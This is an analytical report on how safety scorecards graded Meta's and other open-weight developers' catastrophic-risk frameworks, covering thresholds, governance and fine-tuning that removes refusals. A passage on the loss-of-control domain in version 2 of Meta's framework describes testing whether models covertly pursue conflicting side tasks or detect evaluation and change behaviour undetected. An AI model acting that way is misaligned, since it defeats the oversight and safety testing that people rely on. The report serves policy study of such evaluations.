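# How AI safety scorecards graded Meta and other open-weight developers' safety frameworks

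## What Meta's safety framework says and what the graders were looking for

AI safety scorecards are outside assessments of how well AI companies manage the risk that their models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or the crippling of a large computer network. Three have graded Meta. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from powerful technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which independent experts give companies letter grades. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how mature each company's risk management is. Zach Stein-Perlman's website, AI Lab Watch, scored companies on what they were doing to avoid extreme risks. Meta did poorly on all three, and from 2025 on much of the criticism concerned a single document, its safety framework.

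### Open weights

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Most leading companies keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file, run it and change it. People usually change it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach the model a new skill, but it can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, since that tendency comes from training too.

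Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 version of its safety framework, lists other defences available to a company that hosts its own model: classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, rate limits, monitoring for abuse, identity controls and logging. The company can also ban an account or withdraw the model. It can't apply any of these measures to a copy on somebody else's computer, and nobody can recall the copies. Only the protections inside the model come with the weights, and they only help against a determined user if they are tamper-resistant, meaning that they still work after outsiders have fine-tuned the model.

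If a company misjudges a hosted model, it can add a filter the following week, but a mistake with an open-weight model is permanent, so safety depends almost entirely on the tests before release. Openness also has safety benefits. Meta (2025) argued in the first version of its framework that open release lets outside experts and the wider community assess a model's capabilities for themselves, which should improve the science of risk evaluation for everyone.

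### What the companies promised in Seoul

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, traces the idea to September 2023, when the evaluation group METR wrote about "responsible scaling policies" and Anthropic published the first one. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) made the idea an international promise on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the outset, including Meta and two other open-weight developers, Mistral AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among them.

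The signatories committed to publishing a framework by the next AI summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company mitigates it, explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It would also describe how the company planned to keep risk below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. A definition at the end of the text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which matters a great deal for the grades.

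The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them. It has a clause on securing unreleased weights against theft, but nothing specific on what a company should do before releasing weights openly. Still, a grader could use it almost as a marking scheme. The grader would check which dangers a company's framework covers, how much danger it treats as too much, whether an outsider could tell that a model had crossed that threshold, what the company must then do, and who decides.

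Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, within the deadline and a week before the Paris summit. That was more than eight months after it signed and about seventeen months after Anthropic published its policy.

### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of Meta's framework are most likely the same document with minor corrections. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the text as version 1.1 and dates it 3 February 2025. Meta's own change log has one entry for that day, "Initial version", and no entry for 1.1. Meta also calls the 1.1 text its "first iteration".

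Meta built the framework backwards from the harm. It began with a set of catastrophic outcomes to prevent. For each outcome it wrote one or more threat scenarios, which describe how an attacker might bring the outcome about, and for each scenario it named the "enabling capabilities" a model would need. Tests then look for those capabilities. An outcome had to meet four criteria to be in scope:

- It is plausible, meaning that Meta can trace a causal path to it and simulate a scenario along that path.
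- It is catastrophic: large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- It is "net new", so that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with existing tools.
- Its effects are immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Six outcomes passed, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons.

| Outcome | Threat scenario, in brief |
|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network | AI runs the whole operation, for ransom or theft of trade secrets, far below the black-market price or very fast |
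| Cyber 2: automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software, before defenders can patch them | AI finds flaws that would take expert teams a month or more |
| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | AI runs long confidence scams from first contact to moving the money |
| CB 1: known medium-impact chemical or biological weapons reach people of low or moderate skill | Small cells become able to carry out complex laboratory work |
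| CB 2: high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known agents, reach highly skilled people | A well-resourced group produces such an agent at scale, or upgrades a lesser one |
| CB 3: high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | A group with extensive resources develops a new agent meaningfully faster |

Meta starts testing on an early checkpoint, while the model is still being trained. If the model lacks the enabling capabilities, training continues. If it has them, Meta investigates further, possibly with an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only existing resources, including textbooks, the internet and other AI models. Meta uses the results to place the model at one of three levels.

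A model is at the *moderate* level if it would not provide "significant uplift" towards carrying out a threat scenario, and Meta may release it. A model is *high* if it provides significant uplift, meaning it significantly improves performance on key tasks, but does not enable anyone to execute a scenario. Meta must not release such a model, and must limit access to a core research team while it works to reduce the risk to moderate. A model is *critical* if it would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Meta must then stop development and limit access to a small number of experts.

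In the corporate break-in scenario, a model that makes professional hackers much faster is rated high risk. Meta rates it critical only if it is "an essential controlling factor", such that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". That test is demanding, and it depends on what else an attacker could use as well as on what the model can do. AI Lab Watch's objections begin roughly with this test.

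Even a critical rating can be lowered. Meta pauses development, tries to mitigate the risk, and runs a new exercise to look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and tests the model again, and the rating can drop to high. If it finds none, development stays paused until Meta finds adequate mitigations. This has some logic, since a model that can do one necessary step can't necessarily do all of them. But it also lets Meta change the criteria for a critical rating after a model has met them.

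Meta attached no numbers to any of these levels. It explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to measure uplift definitively, so experts would deliberate and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. The explanation is reasonable, but the process gives outsiders no way to check the result, which is the complaint SaferAI would make.

Meta listed several examples of mitigations: fine-tuning; misuse filtering and response protocols; sanctions screening and location blocking; and staged release, to give the outside world time to prepare. Filtering and location blocking require someone to control users' access to the model, so they are almost entirely unavailable for an open-weight release. Staged release can delay publication but does nothing afterward. The remaining measure is fine-tuning, which anyone who downloads the model can also do.

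### What version 2 changed

Meta's change log dates version 2 to 7 April 2026, when Meta also renamed the document the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta published the accompanying post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, on 8 April, so accounts that rely on the post's date will place version 2 a day late.

The largest change is to the levels. Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for a high or critical rating, and defined the new phrase as being "a material factor" in the outcome. Many more models could meet that standard. Meta also softened the prescribed responses. "Stop" at the critical level became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" at the high level became "Deploy with mitigations".

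Some of the softening is only in the labels. Both versions allow Meta to release a high-risk model only after mitigations have brought the risk down to moderate, and the 2025 text already reserved the critical level for risks that Meta could not mitigate. Version 2 also adds a new route to the critical level, for a model that could substantially contribute to a threat scenario while still in development. But it drops the presumption that work stops until someone finds a way to reduce the risk. Meta may now continue if it has safeguards that it has itself "defined, implemented and validated" to bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

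The four scope criteria were already in the framework in 2025, and Meta changed one of them for version 2. An outcome is now "net new" if nobody could achieve it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". The added phrase matters because, under the old wording, a harm that existing AI models already made possible could fall out of scope as no longer new. Meta did not change its definition of an uplift study to match, so the control group can still use existing AI models.

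The new risk domain is loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with potential for significant real-world impact. The domain covers losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Testing has two stages. The first uses checkpoints, including whether the model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can pursue a side task that conflicts with its main task without doing much worse on the main one. Models that pass a checkpoint face harder tests in the second stage, such as whether they can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, or recognise that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour without being detected.

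Version 2 also includes numerical thresholds. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that scores below 75% in every category is rated moderate or lower. One that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated high, and Meta will not deploy it in that form until it has been tested on realistic attacks against whole networks. For biology, Meta says, as an illustration, that a model above the moderate level should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% under a typical set of adversarial attacks. The 40% figure may be far too low, but readers can debate it, which was hardly possible with "significant uplift".

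The new text is more explicit about open release than the old. In 2025 Meta committed to testing the robustness of mitigations, with methods such as jailbreak attempts, in models it was *not* considering for external release. Version 2 extends those tests to all models. If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, it will also train the model further in the dangerous domain to estimate the most it could do, and it will consider adversaries who can change the model's behaviour through continued training. This is the right threat to test for. But the BioTIER figures measure refusals, and Meta did not specify how many refusals must survive fine-tuning.

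Version 2 also names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people who decide on releases, which the 2025 text left to "a leadership team." Meta also added promises to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, to update it if a closed model later becomes open, and to protect employees who report breaches of the framework.

### From Llama to Muse Spark

Meta became known in AI for Llama, a family of open-weight models, and its 2025 framework said "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". The corresponding passage of version 2 has no such sentence. On 8 April 2026, the day after the date on version 2, Meta launched a new flagship model, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark*, and did not release the weights. Quartz called the model a departure from the Llama releases. Fortune (2026) noted that outside developers could use it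 only through a private preview for select partners, which made it more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

It has since done so. Fortune reported that in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. On 15 October it published an open-weight version of its flagship, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two high-end desktop computers (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", though behind the best Chinese ones.

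The statement that Muse Spark is closed is therefore out of date, but Meta has not gone back to opening all its models. Three days earlier, it had introduced Muse Wonder, available through its API. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes these models as the company's most capable, and *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep them proprietary.

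Meta said it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights are open, and that the model met the release thresholds in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". That is a third name for the framework, so version 2 may already have a successor. In the same announcement, Meta points developers to tools for fine-tuning the model.

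## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, 2024 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), on 11 December 2024, almost eight weeks before Meta published a safety framework. The index gave Meta an F and ranked it last of six companies. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gave Meta a D+ and ranked it fourth of nine. The framework probably accounts for a little over a third of that improvement.

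The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral ratings agency. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Some of its advocacy carries over into the Index. In 2026 reviewers had to consider, among many other things, whether each company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Outside academics and nonprofit leaders assign the grades, but the institute chooses these reviewers and prepares the evidence they read.

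### How the grading works

Staff at the institute collect evidence on each company in grading sheets that cover six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. Each domain has four to ten indicators, such as whether the company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its models. The institute borrows the Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI. Most of the evidence is public, but companies can add to it by answering a survey. In 2026, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not.

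Each reviewer then gives the company a letter grade in the domains that match the reviewer's expertise. On the American grade-point scale used for the index, an A counts as 4, a C as 2 and an F as 0. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so a reviewer can give one indicator more weight than all the others. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much any indicator counted.

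The institute asks reviewers to grade each company against a fixed standard, not against the other companies. For Safety Frameworks, a C means the company has a basic document that "lacks clear thresholds or governance detail", and an F means it has no credible framework.

The institute acknowledges serious limits in the Index, which depends mostly on what companies choose to disclose and so often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. The institute can't verify these disclosures and has to assume that official reports are true. It also acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgments, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) also cautions, regarding Chinese companies, that the Index rewards self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less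 prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI.

### The grades

Each cell below gives the overall grade and score, followed by the grade for Safety Frameworks.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | F (0.65); F | D (1.06); D+ | D (1.10); D+ | D+ (1.32); C- |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D (1.11); F | F (0.62); F | D (1.12); D- | D- (0.88); D- |
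| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37); F | D (1.02); F | F (0.47); F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- (0.98); F | D- (0.87); D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33); F |

Small movements in this table mean very little. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points between July and December 2025 and lost 0.55 by the following July, and it never published a framework. Some of that movement may reflect real changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) credited DeepSeek because its employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks. But the Index also went from 42 indicators to 33, then 35, then 37, and only four reviewers served on all four panels. If six people grade a domain and one of them raises a grade from an F to a C, the domain score rises by a third of a point.

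Meta's gain of 0.22 between the last two editions is well within that range. Its rise since 2024 is about as large as DeepSeek's jump in a single edition, although Meta's score has risen consistently.

### Meta's F in December 2024

All six companies in the first edition had signed the Seoul commitments, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks. Meta's F for Safety Frameworks therefore reflected the lack of a framework, which wasn't due under the Seoul commitments for another two months. Meta, xAI and Zhipu each scored 0.35 in this domain, so at least one reviewer must have graded each of them above an F even though they had published no framework.

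The missing framework barely lowered Meta's overall score. Its six domain scores were 1.50 for Risk Assessment, 1.18 for Current Harms, 0.35 for Safety Frameworks, 0.17 for Existential Safety, 0.80 for Governance and 0 for Transparency and Communication, as the last domain was then called. Their average is 0.67, though the Future of Life Institute printed 0.65. The same calculation gives the printed score for four of the other five companies, so 0.65 may be an error. If Meta had already published a framework as good as Google DeepMind's, which scored 0.80, its average would have risen by only 0.075, to 0.74. That might have raised its grade from an F to a D-, because xAI got a D- with 0.75, but Meta would still have been last.

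Meta's zero for transparency lowered its average far more. With Zhipu's 2.17 in that domain, Meta's average would have been 0.36 higher. Reviewers objected to Meta's lobbying against safety regulation and, above all, to its leaders' repeated dismissal of extreme AI risks.

The AI Safety Index criticised Meta under Current Harms for publishing the weights of its frontier models, because malicious users could easily remove the safeguards. Under Governance, it also said that open release had enabled misuse. But it allowed under Existential Safety that Meta's openness might reduce the risk of power becoming too concentrated.

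The evidence sheets also contain a more specific criticism of Meta's uplift studies for Llama 3.1. In one study, pairs of people spent six hours planning a chemical or biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The institute noted that Meta did not mention removing the model's safety training first, which "would be critical for an open weights model". This is a good objection because a study of the model with its refusals intact may underestimate what an attacker could get from the weights.

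### What reviewers said about the framework

Meta's first framework earned a D+ in July 2025, the same grade as Google DeepMind's. The Future of Life Institute advised Meta to invest much more in technical safety research, "especially tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models", rather than to change the framework's text. It listed this among ways to raise a score "with relatively modest effort", which seems optimistic, since it's an open question whether such safeguards are possible.

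In December 2025 Meta's grade was still D+, while Google DeepMind's had risen to C+. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive and noted that it was the only one with outcome-based thresholds, which are defined by the catastrophe a model might help cause. But the institute judged that Meta's "trigger for mitigation is set too high", a criticism that is consistent with the "uniquely enable" standard of the time. It also found it unclear who had the authority to decide, and advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights.

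Version 2 of Meta's framework partly answered both complaints about the text by lowering its main standard and naming decision-makers. The reviewers raised the grade to C-. They recognised "strong threat modeling" but found the treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. The Future of Life Institute reports four other criticisms of the framework, some more convincing than others.

One of the institute's criticisms is that Meta does not disclose its thresholds. Seven months earlier, the institute had praised Meta for "clear thresholds", and version 2 of Meta's framework contains more numbers than that earlier document. The grading sheet includes some of these numbers. The criticism is mostly fair for biology, because an outsider can't tell from Meta's illustrative refusal rates how much dangerous capability would be too much.

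Reviewers also objected that the framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk". The four criteria an outcome must meet are restrictive, but they date from 2025. Version 2 relaxed one of them and added loss of control, so the scope is wider than it was, though still narrow.

The criticism of Meta's governance is stronger. The framework gives the board a general oversight role but no stated power over whether to develop or deploy a model, while a board committee at OpenAI can reverse a deployment decision. Meta also describes no internal or external audit of its compliance, whereas Anthropic promises an outside review of its procedures about once a year.

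The institute's remaining criticism, that Meta has weakened its commitment to pause, is correct, as the new wording for the critical level shows. But the institute finds the same fault with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so this can't be why Meta's grade is lower than theirs.

### Grades for signatures

When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had not published safety frameworks. The institute instead filled their columns in the grading sheets with the text of pledges they had signed. Mistral's column contains the Seoul commitments, and the three Chinese companies' column contains commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Companies that sign the Chinese commitments agree to appoint someone responsible for AI safety, define realistic risk baselines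 and adopt suitable safety measures for open-source projects.

The sheets include a warning that the pledges are only for reference, but reviewers gave some credit for signing them. One reviewer dismissed them as "generic". Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, while DeepSeek got an F despite signing the same Chinese pledge. The institute said Z.ai and Alibaba did slightly better because they have dedicated safety teams. Z.ai reported a team of more than ten technical staff, though the team's stated work is immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, and not the catastrophic risks a framework is supposed to cover.

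These grades are generous by the Index's own scale, under which a company with no credible framework should get an F. They also put Z.ai and Alibaba only one step below xAI, which has published a framework and got a D. Giving credit for the Seoul commitments is odd too, because their central promise is to publish a framework. In July 2025 the institute was still telling Zhipu to keep that promise.

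Chinese companies arguably have less need of voluntary documents on content labelling and privacy, where China has binding rules. Regulation is a weaker defence of their marks on safety frameworks, because the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks.

### The fine-tuning indicator

The Index deals with open weights most directly in "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", one of nine indicators under Current Harms. The indicator assesses whether fine-tuning can remove a model's safety measures. It treats fine-tuning on the developer's own platform, where the developer can keep its filters running, as safer than releasing the weights, after which only tamper-resistant safeguards could help. If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning or releasing its frontier models, the institute assumes that the public can neither fine-tune them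 nor download their weights.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had released the full weights of their frontier models without tamper-resistant safeguards. It listed Alibaba's best model, Qwen 3.5 Max, as protected, but found no such safeguards in the smaller Qwen models Alibaba had released. It likewise listed the weights of Meta's Muse Spark as "protected" and the older Llama 4 as open, with no tamper-resistant safeguards.

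These entries are not based on attempts to fine-tune the models. The supporting links for DeepSeek and Z.ai lead to download pages for older models, and the link for Mistral is a Google search. The conclusion is still probably right, because a company that had solved this problem would presumably advertise it. But the institute applied the test unevenly. OpenAI and Google have also released smaller open-weight models, and the institute does not mention in their entries whether those models have tamper-resistant safeguards.

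Meta's entry in the fine-tuning table also conflicts with the same edition's user privacy table, which appears to list "Yes" for whether customers can host Meta's frontier model privately. Both tables name Muse Spark as the model. The fine-tuning table is correct, because Meta had not released Muse Spark's weights by June. The "Yes" is probably left over from the Llama period, since the watermarking table also describes Llama 4 in the Muse Spark column. Nobody outside the panel can know which entry a given reviewer relied on.

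The summary makes a similar mistake in saying that Meta's bug bounties cover catastrophic risks. According to the evidence sheet, they cover only privacy and security problems.

### Why Meta's grade rose

Meta's grade for Safety Frameworks rose when the company published a framework, stayed the same for a time, and rose again after it published version 2. This is what one would expect if reviewers were responding to the document. Judging by how the institute assigned letters in 2024, Meta's C- corresponds to an average between 1.7 and 2.0, up from 0.35 at the start. This domain therefore accounts for between 0.23 and 0.28 of the 0.67 rise in Meta's overall score.

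Information Sharing contributed about as much, rising from 0 to a D+. Meta completed the institute's survey in 2026, which it had not done for the previous edition, and reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership. Governance also improved.

An effect from closed release is much harder to find. It would most likely appear in the Current Harms domain, which includes the fine-tuning indicator, but Meta's grade there fell from D+ to D- in the first edition to cover Muse Spark. The Future of Life Institute had just added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. All four sets of safety benchmark results are missing for Muse Spark, most likely because so few outsiders had access to it, so closed release may even have lowered the grade.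 Z.ai, which releases its frontier weights, got a C- in the same domain.

Closed release could still have helped indirectly, since the Safety Frameworks domain gives credit for controlling access to a model and for safeguards such as filters, which developers can rely on only when they host the model. Confidential grades make this impossible to rule out, but the published comments on Meta's framework address its contents. The advice to be more cautious with weights disappeared from Meta's list of recommendations in 2026, but it was also absent from the lists for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which were all still releasing the weights of their best models.

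The panel graded Meta before the company released Muse Spark's weights in October, so the "protected" entry is now out of date.

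## SaferAI's ratings and the criticism that thresholds are vague

SaferAI's ratings are narrower than the AI Safety Index and more favorable to Meta. Since 2025 SaferAI has graded only the text of companies' safety frameworks, and it ranked Meta fourth of twelve companies, one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Its staff have also argued in detail that the thresholds in these frameworks are too vague for outsiders to check.

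Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, score each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it would know if a model exceeded that level. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

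Each criterion gets one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A zero means the company doesn't mention the practice. Commitments worded as "we may" get lower marks than those worded as "we will". The criteria have different weights within each dimension. In risk analysis, for example, setting a risk tolerance counts for 35% and putting it into practice counts for 65%. SaferAI publishes a reason for each of the 780 marks, with quotations where it found any, which makes the marks much easier to dispute than the Index's confidential grades.

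SaferAI checks whether a company has promised something, not whether the company does it or whether the promise is any good, so a company could score well for defining a threshold that is far too high. The paper acknowledges this large limitation.

### What a threshold should contain

In SaferAI's model, a company first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity. The paper's example is less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Nobody can measure this risk directly before release, so the company also chooses a "key risk indicator", a measurable proxy such as a test score, and sets the value at which it must act.

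When a model reaches that value, its safeguards must meet a "key control indicator", a measurable standard for how well they work. For example, the company might require that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeed less than 1% of the time. The company should also explain why safeguards that meet the standard would keep a model at the trigger value within the risk tolerance. If the safeguards can't meet the standard, the company should pause.

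Specific thresholds let outsiders check whether a model exceeds them, which they could not do if a framework only mentioned "significant" capabilities. An early draft of xAI's framework included specific thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

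### Meta's scores since 2024

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, before Meta had a framework. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that SaferAI rated Meta and Mistral "very weak". Anthropic scored highest of the six companies, with 2.2 out of 5, and xAI scored zero. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) puts Meta's score in that round at 14%.

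In July 2025 SaferAI gave Meta 22%, below Anthropic (35%) and OpenAI (33%) but above Google DeepMind (20%), which had scored twice as high as Meta the year before. Publishing a framework surely helped Meta, but the two rounds are poor evidence of how much either company had changed, because SaferAI had also changed what it graded. In 2024 it counted all of a company's public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models, while in 2025 it counted only frameworks. Google DeepMind objected that the ratings left out some of its safety work, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

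The paper followed in December 2025 and was revised in March 2026. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, though SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral were not scored because they had not published frameworks.

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic | Median of twelve |
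|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | 32% | 26% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% | 35% | 49% | 20% |
| Overall | 21% | 20% | 33% | 34% | 18% |

Meta did best at modelling how a danger could turn into harm. It scored 41%, the highest of any company, because it published a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome. But it lost marks for covering only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons without explaining why it left out loss of control, and it scored zero on searching for unknown risks before release.

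Meta also had the highest score for setting a risk tolerance, at only 22%. SaferAI treated the list of catastrophic outcomes as an implicit tolerance. It gave Meta 50% for describing its danger indicators in words and 0% for giving them numerical values. That zero seems inconsistent with a summary in the same paper, which praises Meta's thresholds as "more clearly quantitatively defined". Meta got only 10% for saying what its safeguards must achieve, because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without adequately defining "moderate".

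On risk treatment, SaferAI criticized Meta for listing measures such as "fine-tuning" without saying what it would train the model to do, or which measures applied at which risk level. On governance, SaferAI gave Meta 75% for its process for deciding whether to release a model, but zero for executive risk officer, internal audit, board oversight and a culture in which employees can raise concerns.

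Meta trails Anthropic because it scored lower in risk treatment and especially in governance, not because of vague thresholds. It scored higher than Anthropic in risk analysis, the dimension that covers thresholds.

All these marks are for the 2025 framework. Version 2's additions would probably raise several of the zeros, but its weaker commitment to pause might lower its mark on that criterion.

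### Why Meta could beat Google DeepMind

Meta's one-point lead is very fragile. Between the July ratings and the revised paper, SaferAI cut Meta's mark for its pause commitment from 75% to 50%. Under SaferAI's weights, that cut lowered Meta's overall score by 0.8 points, which explains almost all of its drop from 22% to 21%. Another cut of that size would nearly erase the lead.

Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead to its more explicit promises on threat modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind more often used phrases like "if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also counts what companies do outside their frameworks. In its July 2026 grades, Meta was only one step behind Google DeepMind on frameworks but four steps behind on both current harms and information sharing.

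This doesn't explain why the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), put Google DeepMind's framework well ahead of Meta's. The most likely reason is that the Index's reviewers judged how good each framework's elements were, as well as whether they were present. They thought Meta had set its trigger for mitigation too high, a kind of fault that SaferAI's method largely misses.

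The disagreement is more striking because the two scorecards share material. The Future of Life Institute takes its framework indicators, and evidence for them, from SaferAI. It also relies on AI Lab Watch to track companies' safety research. When all three scorecards agree about Meta, their agreement therefore amounts to less than three independent judgments. If SaferAI and the Index both describe a threshold as unclear, the Index may partly be repeating SaferAI's finding.

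### Checking one threshold

One outcome in Meta's 2025 framework is that known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact reach people with low or moderate skill. Meta's examples of capabilities that would help bring this about are graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, and the ability to summarise technical material for non-experts. Meta places a model at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" the scenario.

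If Meta rates a new model moderate and publishes the weights, an outsider has little basis for checking the rating. Meta doesn't say which test demonstrates PhD-level proficiency or what score is enough. It also doesn't say how much better people must do with the model's help before the uplift is "significant", or how many deaths make an impact "medium".

The word "uniquely" makes the threshold even vaguer. If a rival released an equally capable model the week before, Meta's model could drop from critical to moderate risk without changing. To check the rating, an outsider would need to know which alternatives Meta had considered and when.

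A checkable version might state:

- The company accepts less than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its model is a material factor in an attack that kills 100 or more people.
- It must act if, in a trial using harmless laboratory tasks, untrained people with the model complete at least 10 percentage points more of the tasks than people who have only textbooks and the internet, with no AI.
- The safeguards are good enough if, after outside experts have spent $100,000 on fine-tuning the model, it gives usable answers to less than 1% of a fixed set of dangerous questions.
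- If the safeguards fail that test, the company keeps the weights private.

These figures are illustrative, and real ones would be hard to defend, because nobody knows how to show convincingly that a 10-point gain in a trial corresponds to a particular chance of an attack. But with a numerical threshold, an independent tester could establish whether a model had crossed it, and critics could argue that it was set in the wrong place, neither of which was possible with Meta's 2025 wording.

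### Is the criticism fair?

Meta argued in its defence that the science of evaluation was too immature for numerical thresholds. Stelling and colleagues reply that Meta should still publish the tests and thresholds it uses, and set them conservatively until better ones exist. This seems right, because Meta must have some basis for its decisions, and publishing a provisional number commits it to little more than explaining later changes. Meta did publish some numbers in version 2 of its framework.

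The best argument on Meta's side is that a precise threshold can still be wrong. A company might train its models to pass the published test, or release a dangerous model because it fell just short of the threshold. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the view that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, and say that flexible frameworks may suit a company that is still learning. They object mainly to treating such frameworks as a way to hold companies to account.

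Vagueness is also common among developers that keep their weights private. No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical danger thresholds. Google DeepMind made its framework vaguer by removing the example of a doubling in pace from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Like Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic included a relative standard, allowing themselves to consider how much risk they would add to what competitors were already creating. The Frontier Model Forum has defended some flexibility on this point, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

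Some companies were more specific than Meta. Magic, a small company that makes coding models, promised to act when a model reached 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test. Anyone with access to the model could check whether it had reached that score. SaferAI still gave Magic only 11% overall, because a clear threshold is a small part of what it grades.

SaferAI also estimated that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. This suggests that companies could do much better, and that about half of what SaferAI wants is not yet in any company's framework. The estimate is probably a little low. The paper gives a ceiling of 28% for risk analysis, the same as OpenAI's own score. Combining the best marks on each criterion, as SaferAI did for the other dimensions, gives about 39% and would raise the overall ceiling to about 54%.

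Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling either way, well below the 75% ceiling for governance. Companies can copy audit and board oversight from banking or aviation, but much of the science needed to set good thresholds may not exist yet. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, and call their criteria aspirational. It is therefore fairer to blame Meta for its zero on internal audit than for failing to calculate the probability of a biological attack.

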